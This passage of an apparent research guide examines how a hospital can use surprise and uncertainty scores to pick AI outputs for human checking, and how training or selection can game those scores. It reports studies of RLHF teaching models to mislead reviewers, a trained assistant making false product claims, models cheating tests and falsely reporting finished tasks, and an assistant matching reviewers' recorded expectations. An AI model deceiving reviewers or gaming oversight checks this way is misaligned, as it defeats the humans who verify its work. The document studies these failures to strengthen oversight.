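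This fits the earlier evidence that token surprisal doesn't distinguish unusual wording from unusual content. A variable name can be improbable but harmless, and a programmer who inspects several such names without finding a fault will soon stop looking. A prediction of what people would change is closer to what a reviewer needs, because it draws on human judgements about code. But it can't reveal errors that programmers habitually overlook.

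The same warning also changes different reviewers' beliefs by very different amounts. The reference model in the earlier example marks 60% of false reports and 10% of true ones when its mistakes are independent of the assistant's. A mark then divides the odds that the report is true by 6, and the absence of a mark multiplies them by 2.25.

| | Analyst | Geriatrician |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the report on falls | 89% | 28% |
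| If the model marks the report | 58% | 6% |
| If the model doesn't mark it | 95% | 47% |

The mark matters most to the analyst, since the geriatrician was going to order a strong check anyway. It raises the likelihood ratio the analyst needs to reach the hospital's 95% standard from 2.3, which a light check can provide, to 14.

The absence of a mark also affects the analyst most, which is dangerous. It raises his confidence in the report to 94.8%, just below the standard, so in practice he would accept it. If the reference model shares the assistant's mistakes and marks only 20% of false reports, his confidence should be 90%, but he can't know that. The geriatrician would order a check in either case. A hospital that adds warnings for novices should therefore tell them how many errors the warnings miss, and test that they don't treat the absence of a warning as approval.

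### What each reviewer can do with a high score

When an output differs from what the geriatrician expected, she can usually say why she expected something else, and she can use that reason to decide what to check. She thinks the drug makes patients dizzy, so she might ask whether the patients who fell had already stopped taking it, which would make the drug look protective. The analyst's high score is more likely to reflect something he hasn't learned, so he should first look the claim up in a textbook or ask a colleague. If it is standard knowledge, he can skip a lengthy check.

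A reviewer needs less expertise to start investigating a high surprisal under a reference model. Without any knowledge of medicine, the analyst can reword the conclusion and then reverse it to see whether the wording or the claim caused the score. If the claim caused it, he can't tell whether the claim is wrong or the model never learned the fact. The geriatrician can often tell by reading the sentence, and she will recognise a new brand name for an old drug at once.

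Disagreement among answers is the most useful signal for a novice, because it shows him alternatives he might not have thought of. If seven runs find that falls halved and three find no effect, the analyst can compare the code to find what differs. Perhaps the three runs counted patients who died during follow-up and the seven dropped them. He may not know which choice is right, but he now has a specific question that the geriatrician can answer. She can also dismiss disagreement that arises only because a question has several good answers.

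When an input's distance from the checked cases is high, the analyst knows that the assistant's good record may not apply. He can find out what is unusual about the input, such as the patients' age, and stop relying on the assistant's usual success rate. Judging whether the difference matters takes medical knowledge. The geriatrician knows that age changes how patients respond to blood-pressure drugs and that a new layout for discharge notes doesn't.

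A low score, by contrast, gives neither reviewer much reason to skip a check, but only the geriatrician has an independent expectation that might contradict the score.

### How much an expert's expectation should count

The case for letting the expert's expectation decide is strongest for the kinds of claims she has seen confirmed or refuted many times, because a good prior comes from such feedback. Replication research gives this approach much weaker support than one might expect, and there are serious objections to it.

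Expertise is narrow. The geriatrician is an expert on older patients but close to a novice on the statistical model that the assistant used, so she could miss a fault in the model as easily as the analyst could. She may also not notice where her knowledge ends. In the cancer study, experts reported an average confidence of 77% in their forecasts and trainees reported 76%, so stated confidence would not have helped anyone decide whom to ask. The quiz, publishing experience and training in research methods also did not give Marcoci and colleagues a reliable way to pick accurate forecasters. A hospital can pick reviewers better by keeping each reviewer's recorded priors and scoring them, subject by subject, against claims that it later checks.

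Experts in a field also learn from the same textbooks and colleagues, so they may all be wrong together. For *n* people with equally large random errors, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is about as good as that of this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.2, for example, five geriatricians are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. If a shared guideline raised the correlation to 0.6, they would be equivalent to 1.5. Adding a pharmacist or a statistician might then help more than adding a sixth geriatrician, even if the added reviewer were less accurate alone.

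Orthodoxy does more damage to checking when it is false and the assistant repeats it than when it makes experts doubt a true discovery. If the assistant repeats a false orthodoxy, the output surprises no expert, so nobody checks it and the error goes uncorrected. The optimism of cancer researchers about experiments near their own work looks like an example. An outsider who asks why everyone believes the claim may be useful enough to justify a few false alarms. People usually worry more about experts rejecting true discoveries, but a low prior leads to a demanding check, which a true claim should pass. The main drawback is that the check takes extra time and money.

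Finally, experts are scarce. Wintle and colleagues' procedure took five people about half an hour per claim, or 2.5 hours of skilled work. Reviewing the 500 hypotheses from a single *AutoDiscovery* search this way would take 1,250 hours. The hospital can't buy that much of the geriatrician's time, and it would be a poor use of her time to confirm things she already knows, such as that standing up makes older patients dizzy.

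The geriatrician's time is most useful on claims that a novice finds plausible and that would do harm if they were false. The analyst can't rely on his own surprise to find these claims, because they seem plausible to him. The hospital could find them by having the geriatrician record her priors for a random sample of the questions the analyst handles. For example, if her priors are often much lower than his on questions about side effects, the hospital can send her all the reports on side effects and leave the analyst the ones on which they tend to agree.

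## How easily each measure can be gamed

Most of the evidence so far comes from outputs that nobody had adjusted to score well. But once a hospital uses a surprise score to decide which reports to check, there is an incentive to lower the score, because low-scoring reports get accepted sooner. Gaming means lowering the score without making the report more correct. People can do this deliberately, but selection or training can also cause it without anyone intending it.

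### Selection, training and deliberate effort

In the earlier example, the reference model marks 60% of false reports and 10% of true ones, and an unmarked report raises the geriatrician's probability that the report is true from 28% to 47%. Suppose the assistant writes five drafts of each report, and the software shows her an unmarked one whenever there is one. If the model marks each draft independently, a false report has a 92% chance of yielding at least one unmarked draft (1 − 0.6⁵), and a true report is almost certain to yield one. The likelihood ratio of an unmarked report falls from 2.25 to 1.08, and her probability rises only to 30%. Real drafts of one report resemble one another, so the ratio would fall less, but she can't estimate how much less without knowing how many drafts there were. The hospital could cause this problem without meaning to hide anything, by choosing the draft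 that reads most naturally.

Picking the best-scoring output improves the score even if the score is pure noise. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, shows this with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which ones they will prefer. When Wu corrupted half of those choices, picking the highest-scoring answers gave no better results than picking at random, even though the scores kept rising.

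Training has a wider effect than selection because it changes future outputs. If reinforcement learning rewards low surprise scores, later outputs will tend to score lower too. This can happen even if the assistant's supplier never sees a surprise score. Suppose the hospital tells the supplier which reports its reviewers accepted, and the supplier trains the assistant on those verdicts. If reviewers accept unsurprising reports more readily, training will favour such reports.

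A manager who wants a report accepted could deliberately game the measure, as could a model that covertly pursues its own goal. Either can also adapt when the hospital changes its threshold or measure.

### Training on people's approval

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers build a reward model from people's judgements, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing.

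In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
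|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. If reviewers had accepted every correct answer in the first row, their acceptance would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.4 before training and 1.5 after it. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

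Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the experiment's code. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they fixed both flaws, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the flaws back but kept the newer model, it learned little but no longer showed the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell.

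They repeated only the setting in the table's second row, and without human reviewers. They also accept the general risk, and say that commercial systems trained on users' reactions have already shown it. The original claim now holds only in a narrower form, that approval teaches persuasion when whoever gives it can't see the evidence. In the experiment, a bug hid the evidence from the reward model, but a hospital reviewer could easily be in the same position after approving a two-page summary without opening the records. Even the human reviewers, who did have the story, had only three minutes for a text that takes about a quarter of an hour to read.

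Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a small model trained for user satisfaction in a simulated shop. Customers wanted an item with a particular feature, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest item. Before training, it claimed that this item had the feature in 87.5% of cases where it did and 11.8% of cases where it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of 1.4. When the information was missing, training raised the share of such claims from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it still had the facts but no longer reported them reliably.

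A persuasive argument can make a false claim feel unsurprising to a reviewer, but it can't change a probability the reviewer wrote down before reading it. An assistant can still game that written probability by telling reviewers what they hope or expect to hear. If it had learned the geriatrician's views, it could report the rise in falls she expects, whatever the records showed, and score only 0.7 bits.

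### Repeating a claim until it seems familiar

A claim can also become less surprising because the reviewer's expectations have changed. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. In an early study described in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Hasher and colleagues had people judge true and false statements on three occasions over four weeks. People rated repeated statements, including false ones, as more valid than new ones.

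In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for signs of publication bias, repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

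Relevant knowledge only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted among people who had that knowledge, and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same for climate change, a subject on which people hold firm views. But repetition didn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

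Suppose the assistant mentions in every weekly summary that the drug may reduce falls. A reviewer who fills in the form a month later may find the claim more likely, even though nobody has checked it. At the hospital's 3-bit threshold, a claim goes unchecked if its prior is at least 12.5%. The geriatrician's prior of 2% would have to rise more than sixfold, and she may find the claim too implausible for repetition to persuade her. A colleague who started at 10% would have to move by only 2.5 percentage points. Anyone who influences what reviewers read can raise their priors this way, including a drug company, an enthusiastic colleague or the assistant itself.

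Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it reduced the effect to 0.10 standard deviations, and may have eliminated it. The effect was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read or heard the statement. Warning people that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. The benefit of an early judgement seems to fade after about two days, so the hospital should keep the number the reviewer first wrote down rather than rely on the reviewer to stay sceptical.

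### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Sample disagreement falls when an assistant's answers become more alike, and the developer controls how alike they are through training. When a set of problems has no answer key, one common method rewards agreement directly by treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct and rewarding every answer that matches it.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, using 32 answers to each problem. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy on unseen problems roughly doubled at its peak. But on the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the agreement reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same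 final answer to almost every question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also worked out the top speed of a wheel correctly and answered 0. All its other attempts at these questions ended in 0 too, so each one earned the full reward. A reviewer who measured semantic entropy would have got zero bits, the most reassuring score possible.

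None of this requires intent to deceive, because a matching answer earns the reward whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues mathematically that this reward pushes the probability of a model's most common answer towards 1. After enough of this training, the assistant, whose answers about which patients benefit most now vary, could give the same answer every time without any new evidence.

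*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several methods that reward agreement among a model's own answers or its confidence, and all of them eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. They helped only while the model's confidence matched its correctness. A full collapse is easy to notice, so the earlier stages should worry a reviewer more. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of answers that matched the most common one rose much faster in training on agreement than in training on correct answers.

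There is good evidence on the other side. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why many wrong majority answers can do little damage. Each training step adds up small changes to the model from many questions, 256 in their main experiment. If there are *B* changes of size *s*, and ρ is their average alignment, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction, then:

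$$\text{size of the total change} = s\sqrt{B\,(1+(B-1)\rho)}$$

A set of 256 changes of size 1 adds up to 16 if their directions are unrelated and to 256 if they all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors that wrong majorities caused in five models and found them about as unrelated to one another as errors from a random reward. The useful part of the training signal shared a direction, so it grew larger than the errors. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by a single rule for all questions destroyed it.

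Training on agreement should work when mistakes are specific to single questions and fail when the same mistake, such as a common misconception, affects many questions. Training on correct answers still gave better final results.

Even where the method works, it can weaken the reviewer's warning, because the model trained on agreement mainly became more consistent from one answer to the next. Suppose that all ten of an assistant's answers agree for 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Full agreement is then 3.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If training raises these shares to 95% and 80%, it is only 1.2 times as likely, even if the assistant now makes fewer false claims.

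Developers have several ways to delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that requires agreement across rephrased versions of a question, which kept accuracy stable where plain majority voting made it fall sharply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. A hospital that buys an assistant can't apply any of these methods, but it can ask the supplier whether the assistant was trained on agreement.

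### Agreement among models, likelihood and distance

Ensemble disagreement is harder to game on purpose, because several models have to change and usually no single company controls them all. But models can come to agree without coordination. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists shared training data, training methods and reward models as reasons for AI outputs to be wrong together. This sharing may be one source of the overlap that Kim and colleagues found on public leaderboards.

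Bowkis and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who treat such evidence as independent when they combine it. Suppose ten AI analyses each support the claim about falls with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the analyses are independent, together they raise the geriatrician's probability from 2% to 95%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and the last nine add nothing to the first, her probability should rise only to 4%.

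A developer could also make an ensemble less independent of the assistant by using one of its members to grade the assistant during training. That model's later approval would mostly be evidence that the training had worked.

A report's likelihood under a reference model depends on its wording, which the assistant and anyone who edits the report control. Its distance from the training data depends on which data the developer chose and on the report's wording, features or claims, whichever the method compares. Detectors tested only on data that wasn't designed to evade them have done worse against opponents who adapt to them.

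Ordinary training also puts pressure on both scores, because it teaches a language model to produce probable text. The closest evidence on rewarding likelihood itself comes from rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers, which eventually led to collapse, as did other rewards. Wilson and colleagues also found that rewarding confident answers moved a model in a measurably worse direction than rewarding agreement did. A separate reference model might be harder to game, but these experiments didn't test one.

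If the hospital measures distance from its own checked cases, a reviewer's mistake can lower later scores. Once the software has stored a false report as confirmed, other reports with the same error will be close to it.

### Whether training hides the mistakes that remain

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval can concentrate an AI's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. On some tasks there is no clear test of success, and people's judgement is systematically flawed. Training on their feedback rewards work that looks correct to them, which removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the rest. The paper is about AI agents that do research on making later AI systems safe, but the reasoning applies wherever people judge work they can't fully verify.

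In a hospital that checks surprising outputs, feedback from reviewers could therefore gradually make surprise less useful for finding errors. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors, half of which surprise the reviewers. The reviewers catch 90% of the surprising errors and 20% of the others. The supplier then trains the assistant on their verdicts, and each kind of error becomes rarer in proportion to how often the reviewers caught it.

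| | Surprising errors | Unsurprising errors | Share caught | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 55% | 45 |
| After training | 5 | 40 | 28% | 32.5 |

The catch rate halves, as the argument predicts, but reviewers also miss fewer errors, so concentration alone doesn't make the assistant more dangerous. It does become more dangerous if the hospital sees fewer errors, concludes that it can check less, and gives the assistant riskier work, or if training creates new errors that reviewers find convincing.

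Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training can create such errors. They measured acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise in acceptance can't have come from training correcting the easier questions. The flaws in the set-up make the size of this effect doubtful. Liang and colleagues found clearer evidence. Their shop assistant made far more false claims after training, though it was a small model in an artificial setting.

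Wilson and colleagues' experiments on agreement suggest that label errors cancel when they are unrelated and add up when they follow a rule. If this also holds for human reviewers, their random slips should do little harm in training, but a blind spot they all share, which is the subject of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, should do a lot. This extension is an inference, because the experiments used mathematics problems with known answers.

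Other evidence does not settle the argument. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded on ten known safety problems, but public benchmarks and automated tools could measure that success. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues offer no measurements of their own and consider many current errors relatively easy to catch. Among their examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples.

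The argument is therefore a good reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as training on their approval continues, but a weaker reason to expect more undetected errors in total. A hospital can also learn from its mistakes in time, which Bowkis and colleagues think safety research cannot do. If the drug doesn't reduce falls, the wards' records should eventually show it, whereas an advanced AI that people wrongly judged safe might do catastrophic harm before anyone corrected the error.

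### Protecting the scores

The most direct protection is to keep the score, and anything that depends on it, out of training and selection. The hospital can send the supplier the results of independent checks and withhold the list of reports that reviewers accepted without one. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were actually correct, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong ones misled reviewers far less often. Independent checks take more work than approvals, so there will be fewer of them. They will also mostly cover surprising reports unless the hospital checks some others at random.

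Recording expectations beforehand protects the score from persuasive writing, and from repetition if the reviewer answers early enough. The software should store the answers where neither the reviewer nor the assistant can change them, because people are poor at noticing changes to their own judgements. In Wu's study, people comparing unfamiliar texts missed 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their preference. Language models did well at the same task only when their earlier reasoning was in their context, and missed over half of the swaps without it. The hospital should also hide the forms from the assistant, which could otherwise learn to report whatever the reviewer expects.

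If the reference model is private, suppliers and users can't test their outputs against it. The model must also be independent of the assistant, or it will share the assistant's mistakes even if nobody games it. A hospital could take an open model from another developer, train it further on medical text and keep the result private. The hospital's own software could still choose the lowest-scoring draft, so it should record the number of drafts and score them all.

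Any defence needs to be tested on the kind of errors that will occur in use. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of error in a model's internal activity. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models that RLHF had made misleading. A hospital that tested its warnings only on errors it had planted could greatly overestimate how well they work.

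### How resistant each measure is

The table separates experimental results from what follows only by reasoning.

| Measure | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's surprise after reading | RLHF raised acceptance of wrong answers, in a disputed experiment. Repetition raises perceived truth. | Reviewers who don't see the underlying evidence are the easiest to persuade. |
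| Reviewer's recorded prior | Judging truth at first sight greatly reduces the effect of repetition. | Persuasive writing can't lower the score, but an assistant that knows the prior can match it. |
| Likelihood under a reference model | Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers eventually leads to collapse. | Choosing among drafts weakens the score. A private, independent model should resist longer. |
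| Sample disagreement | Rewarding agreement can produce unanimous wrong answers. | Milder training can make agreement less informative before accuracy falls. |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models from different companies share many errors. | Deliberate gaming is hard, but common training data can have the same effect. |
| Distance from training data | Adaptive opponents have beaten detectors that did well on unsuspecting data. | Errors stored as confirmed cases make later errors look familiar. |

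A reviewer's recorded prior looks the hardest to game, provided that the reviewer knows the subject and the assistant can't see the form on which it is recorded. To change that prior, someone would need access to what the reviewer reads over weeks, while a developer can change how much an assistant's samples disagree in a single training run. An ensemble is harder to influence than one assistant, but it protects little against a mistake all its members learned. For likelihood and distance, access to the model or the set of checked cases probably matters more than the formula, because outsiders have less to work with when these are private.

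The amount of evidence in each row reflects how much researchers have studied that measure, not how easily it can be gamed. They have studied training on agreement closely because it is an inexpensive way to improve a model, but they have had no similar reason to train a model to stay close to a hospital's past cases.

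## Using the four measures together

A hospital can use more than one measure, because each misses errors that another can catch. If training has lowered an assistant's score on one measure, its score on another may still be high.

| | Reviewer's prior | Reference model | Disagreement | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose expectations | The reviewer's | A trusted model's | The assistant's own, or several models' | Nobody's: past data stand in for them |
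| What it needs | A form completed before reading, about a minute per question | A model that reveals token probabilities | About ten more answers, or other models | The training data, or a store of checked cases |
| What it catches | Claims that conflict with what the reviewer knows | Breaks from a familiar pattern | Answers that depend on chance | Unfamiliar inputs and rare facts |
| What it misses | Mistakes the reviewer also believes | False claims in conventional prose | Mistakes repeated every time | Common misconceptions |
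| Value to a novice | Low, since too much seems plausible | Moderate, since he can test wording against claim | High, since it shows him alternatives | Moderate, since it warns that a good record may not apply |
| Value to an expert | High on subjects where she has had feedback | Moderate, since she can dismiss odd wording quickly | Moderate, since she can dismiss open questions | Moderate, since she can judge whether the difference matters |
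| Resistance to gaming | High if the assistant can't see the form | Low if the model is public, higher if private | Low for one model, higher for several | Depends on who controls the data |

### Reading the scores side by side

The report that the drug cuts falls by half scores 5.6 bits of surprise for the geriatrician and 1.7 for the analyst. The reference model gives it 2.3 bits when the two options are fewer falls and more falls. Nine of the assistant's ten answers agree, so the sample entropy is 0.47 bits, and the report's prose is close to the training data. Only the geriatrician's score exceeds the hospital's 3-bit threshold.

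The four results in favour of the report don't outweigh the one against it by number alone. The analyst knows little about the drug, ordinary prose can describe a false result, the two models may share mistakes, and all ten runs used the same records.

The low scores do help show what kind of fault to look for. If one run had made a mistake, the other runs would probably have disagreed with it. A wrong report with this pattern is more likely to have a fault that every run shares, such as a miscoded column, so another ten runs would not help. The geriatrician should ask for an analysis of different records, or have someone compare the column with the original charts. A real discovery would produce the same pattern, so she needs one of these checks to distinguish it from a shared fault.

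Sometimes disagreement between runs is high but no reviewer is surprised. When asked which patients benefit most, the assistant named three groups across its runs, which gave 1.49 bits of disagreement. Each answer sounds reasonable, so neither reviewer would object to whichever one they saw. Either the question has several good answers or the assistant is guessing. The reviewer can ask a narrower question, such as which of the three groups had the largest drop in falls per patient. If the answers still vary, nobody should act on one of them until someone has compared the runs.

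In other cases the models give a claim a low probability but the expert isn't surprised by it. Suppose the assistant correctly summarises a trial published last month, which the geriatrician has read. The reference model gives the result a low probability and the training text doesn't contain it, but all ten answers agree because the assistant has the trial report. The models are probably out of date, so the right check is to open the trial report. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well AI models spot invented references in scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main test, which were mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Most of the models tested flagged too many papers newer than their training data.

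Finally, every score may be low. Most such outputs from a good assistant will be right, but some will be wrong, for example because they repeat a misconception the reviewer and the models share. To catch these errors, the hospital has to choose outputs for checking by their stakes or at random.

### Putting the scores on one scale

To sort thousands of outputs into one queue, the hospital has to combine the scores. It can't just add them, even when several are in bits, because the total would mostly reflect whichever score varied most. The entropy of ten answers is at most about 3.3 bits, while a prior of 0.1% gives about 10 bits and a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit.

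One way to compare scores from different measures is to replace each score with its rank among past outputs. This requires no checked cases, but every measure will rank some outputs in its top 5%, even if it doesn't predict errors. If the hospital has enough checked cases, it is better to calibrate each measure by finding how often outputs with a given score were wrong. Suppose 3% of reports with an entropy below 0.5 bits were wrong, and 20% of those above 1.5 bits. The hospital can compare these error rates directly with the rates for any other measure.

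Calibrated scores can still overlap. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and two measures each mark 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. One mark multiplies the odds of an error by 6, which raises the probability of an error to 11%. If the measures are independent, two marks multiply the odds by 36 and raise the probability to 42%. If the second measure always marks the same outputs as the first, the probability stays at 11%. The hospital should therefore check how often outputs with both marks were wrong.

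A simple classifier can learn such overlaps from checked cases. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers on scores for disagreement, token probability and models' ratings of answers. The best classifier beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and data set. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 on one set of mathematics problems, but on code it rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 for each of the four models. Combining different ways of comparing repeated answers nearly always improved detection, but combining scores based on token probability barely helped.

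The simpler classifiers needed only 100 to 200 checked answers, but if 2% of the hospital's outputs are wrong, 200 of them will include about four errors, too few to learn from. Chauhan and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on one data set lost at most 0.03 in AUROC when applied to another in the same field. They didn't test whether it carries over to a different subject or a different assistant, so the hospital should recalibrate when it changes either. *UQLM* (2025) describes a free software package that averages such scores, with weights that the user can set or tune.

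*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* adds a model's disagreement with itself to its extra disagreement with other models. Adding them makes sense because both use the same measure of similarity. With the total number of answers held at ten, the sum raised AUROC by 0.15 on questions that require several facts, but by much less on questions about common misconceptions and school mathematics. For GPT-4o on difficult factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

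No single score is best everywhere. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model score another's answers by perplexity, as a reference model would. This cross-model perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.75 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy. On school mathematics, semantic entropy did better, at 0.73 compared with 0.62. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the answering model's own token-level uncertainty scored 0.85.

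None of these combinations included a reviewer's prior, and averaging could easily hide how surprising the reviewer would find an output. Suppose the report on falls ranks at the 98th percentile for the geriatrician's surprise, and at the 50th, 60th and 20th for the reference model, sample disagreement and distance. The average is 57, which would put the report near the middle of the queue. A high score from a reviewer with a good record on the subject should trigger a check by itself. If a reviewer has ticked "no view", the software should leave their score out instead of counting it as zero.

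### When errors are rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a measure marks 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It marks 12 wrong outputs and 98 correct ones, so only 11% of the 110 marked outputs are wrong, and eight wrong outputs go unmarked. The measure is still useful, since 110 outputs picked at random would include about two wrong ones.

If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *C* the share of wrong outputs caught and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

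$$\text{checks per error found} = 1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F}{C}$$

This gives 1 + 49 × (0.1 / 0.6), or 9.2 checks. If the measure caught every error, the figure would drop to 5.9. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would reduce it to 5.1.

The citation checkers in *HALLMARK* show the same effect. If 2% of references are invented, the best of the independent models raise 6 to 10 flags for each invented reference they find, and the worst more than 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the most reliable flags, missed over half of the invented references.

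*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained hallucinations. One specially trained model flagged 272 reviews, including all 20 of these. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so people would need to read only about 20 reviews. Finding the other three would mean reading about 250 more, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes.

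Rare errors also distort statistics. If the hospital counted marks as errors, it would conclude that 11% of outputs were wrong instead of 2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out that false alarms dominate such estimates when the thing being counted is rare, and uses a standard correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share marked} - F}{C - F} = \frac{0.11-0.10}{0.60-0.10} = 0.02$$

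The correction is fragile. If the false-alarm rate were really 9%, the same 110 marks would imply that 3.9% of outputs were wrong.

A second measure can reduce either false alarms or misses, depending on the rule for combining the two measures. The table assumes that both measures have the rates above and are independent.

| Which outputs to check | Outputs checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
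|---|---|---|---|
| Those marked by one measure | 110 | 12 | 8 |
| Those marked by either | 203 | 17 | 3 |
| Those marked by both | 17 | 7 | 13 |

Real measures overlap, so a second one will change these numbers less.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to identify the specific fault. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, finding a few valid mathematical proofs among many invalid ones. In their method, a model proposes specific errors in a proof, then a model judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate it. On research-level problems, judging a proposed error instead of the whole proof raised the same model's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90. The full method sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than methods based on repeated votes, while rejecting valid ones at the same low rate. Before asking the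 geriatrician, a hospital could similarly ask a model to name a fault that would explain a high score. But this check can also dismiss real errors, and faults in medical reports may be harder to confirm than a gap in a proof.

### What a partial check can establish

A long report may be too big to check in full even after the software has marked it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated what a reviewer can conclude from checking only some of its claims. If *f* of a report's *n* claims are false and the reviewer checks *b* of them at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

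$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{n-f}{b}\bigg/\binom{n}{b}$$

In their example, a report has 40 claims, two of them false, and the reviewer checks five. The chance that both false claims are among the 35 unchecked ones is 35/40 × 34/39, or 76%.

A pass is therefore weak evidence that the report is correct. Suppose the reviewer thinks the report is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain two false claims. A correct report always passes, and one with two false claims passes with probability 0.76, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.76, or 1.3. It raises the probability that the report is correct from 50% to only 57%. To reach the hospital's 95% standard, the reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40 claims.

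The problem gets worse as reports get longer. If a report has two false claims and a reviewer checks five claims, the chance of missing both false ones is 22% when the report has 10 claims and 88% when it has 80. Anyone who wants a report to pass can therefore pad it with true but trivial claims. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula on sets of claims from two fact-checking collections. They assumed that reviewers recognise every false claim they check, so real reviewers will miss more.

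The reviewer can use surprise scores to decide where to make the five checks. The next table extends the example with calculations that are not in the paper. It shows the chance of missing both false claims, depending on how many of them are among the ten most surprising claims.

| How the reviewer spends five checks | Both in the top ten | One in the top ten | Neither in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
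| At random among all 40 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| All among the top ten | 22% | 50% | 100% |
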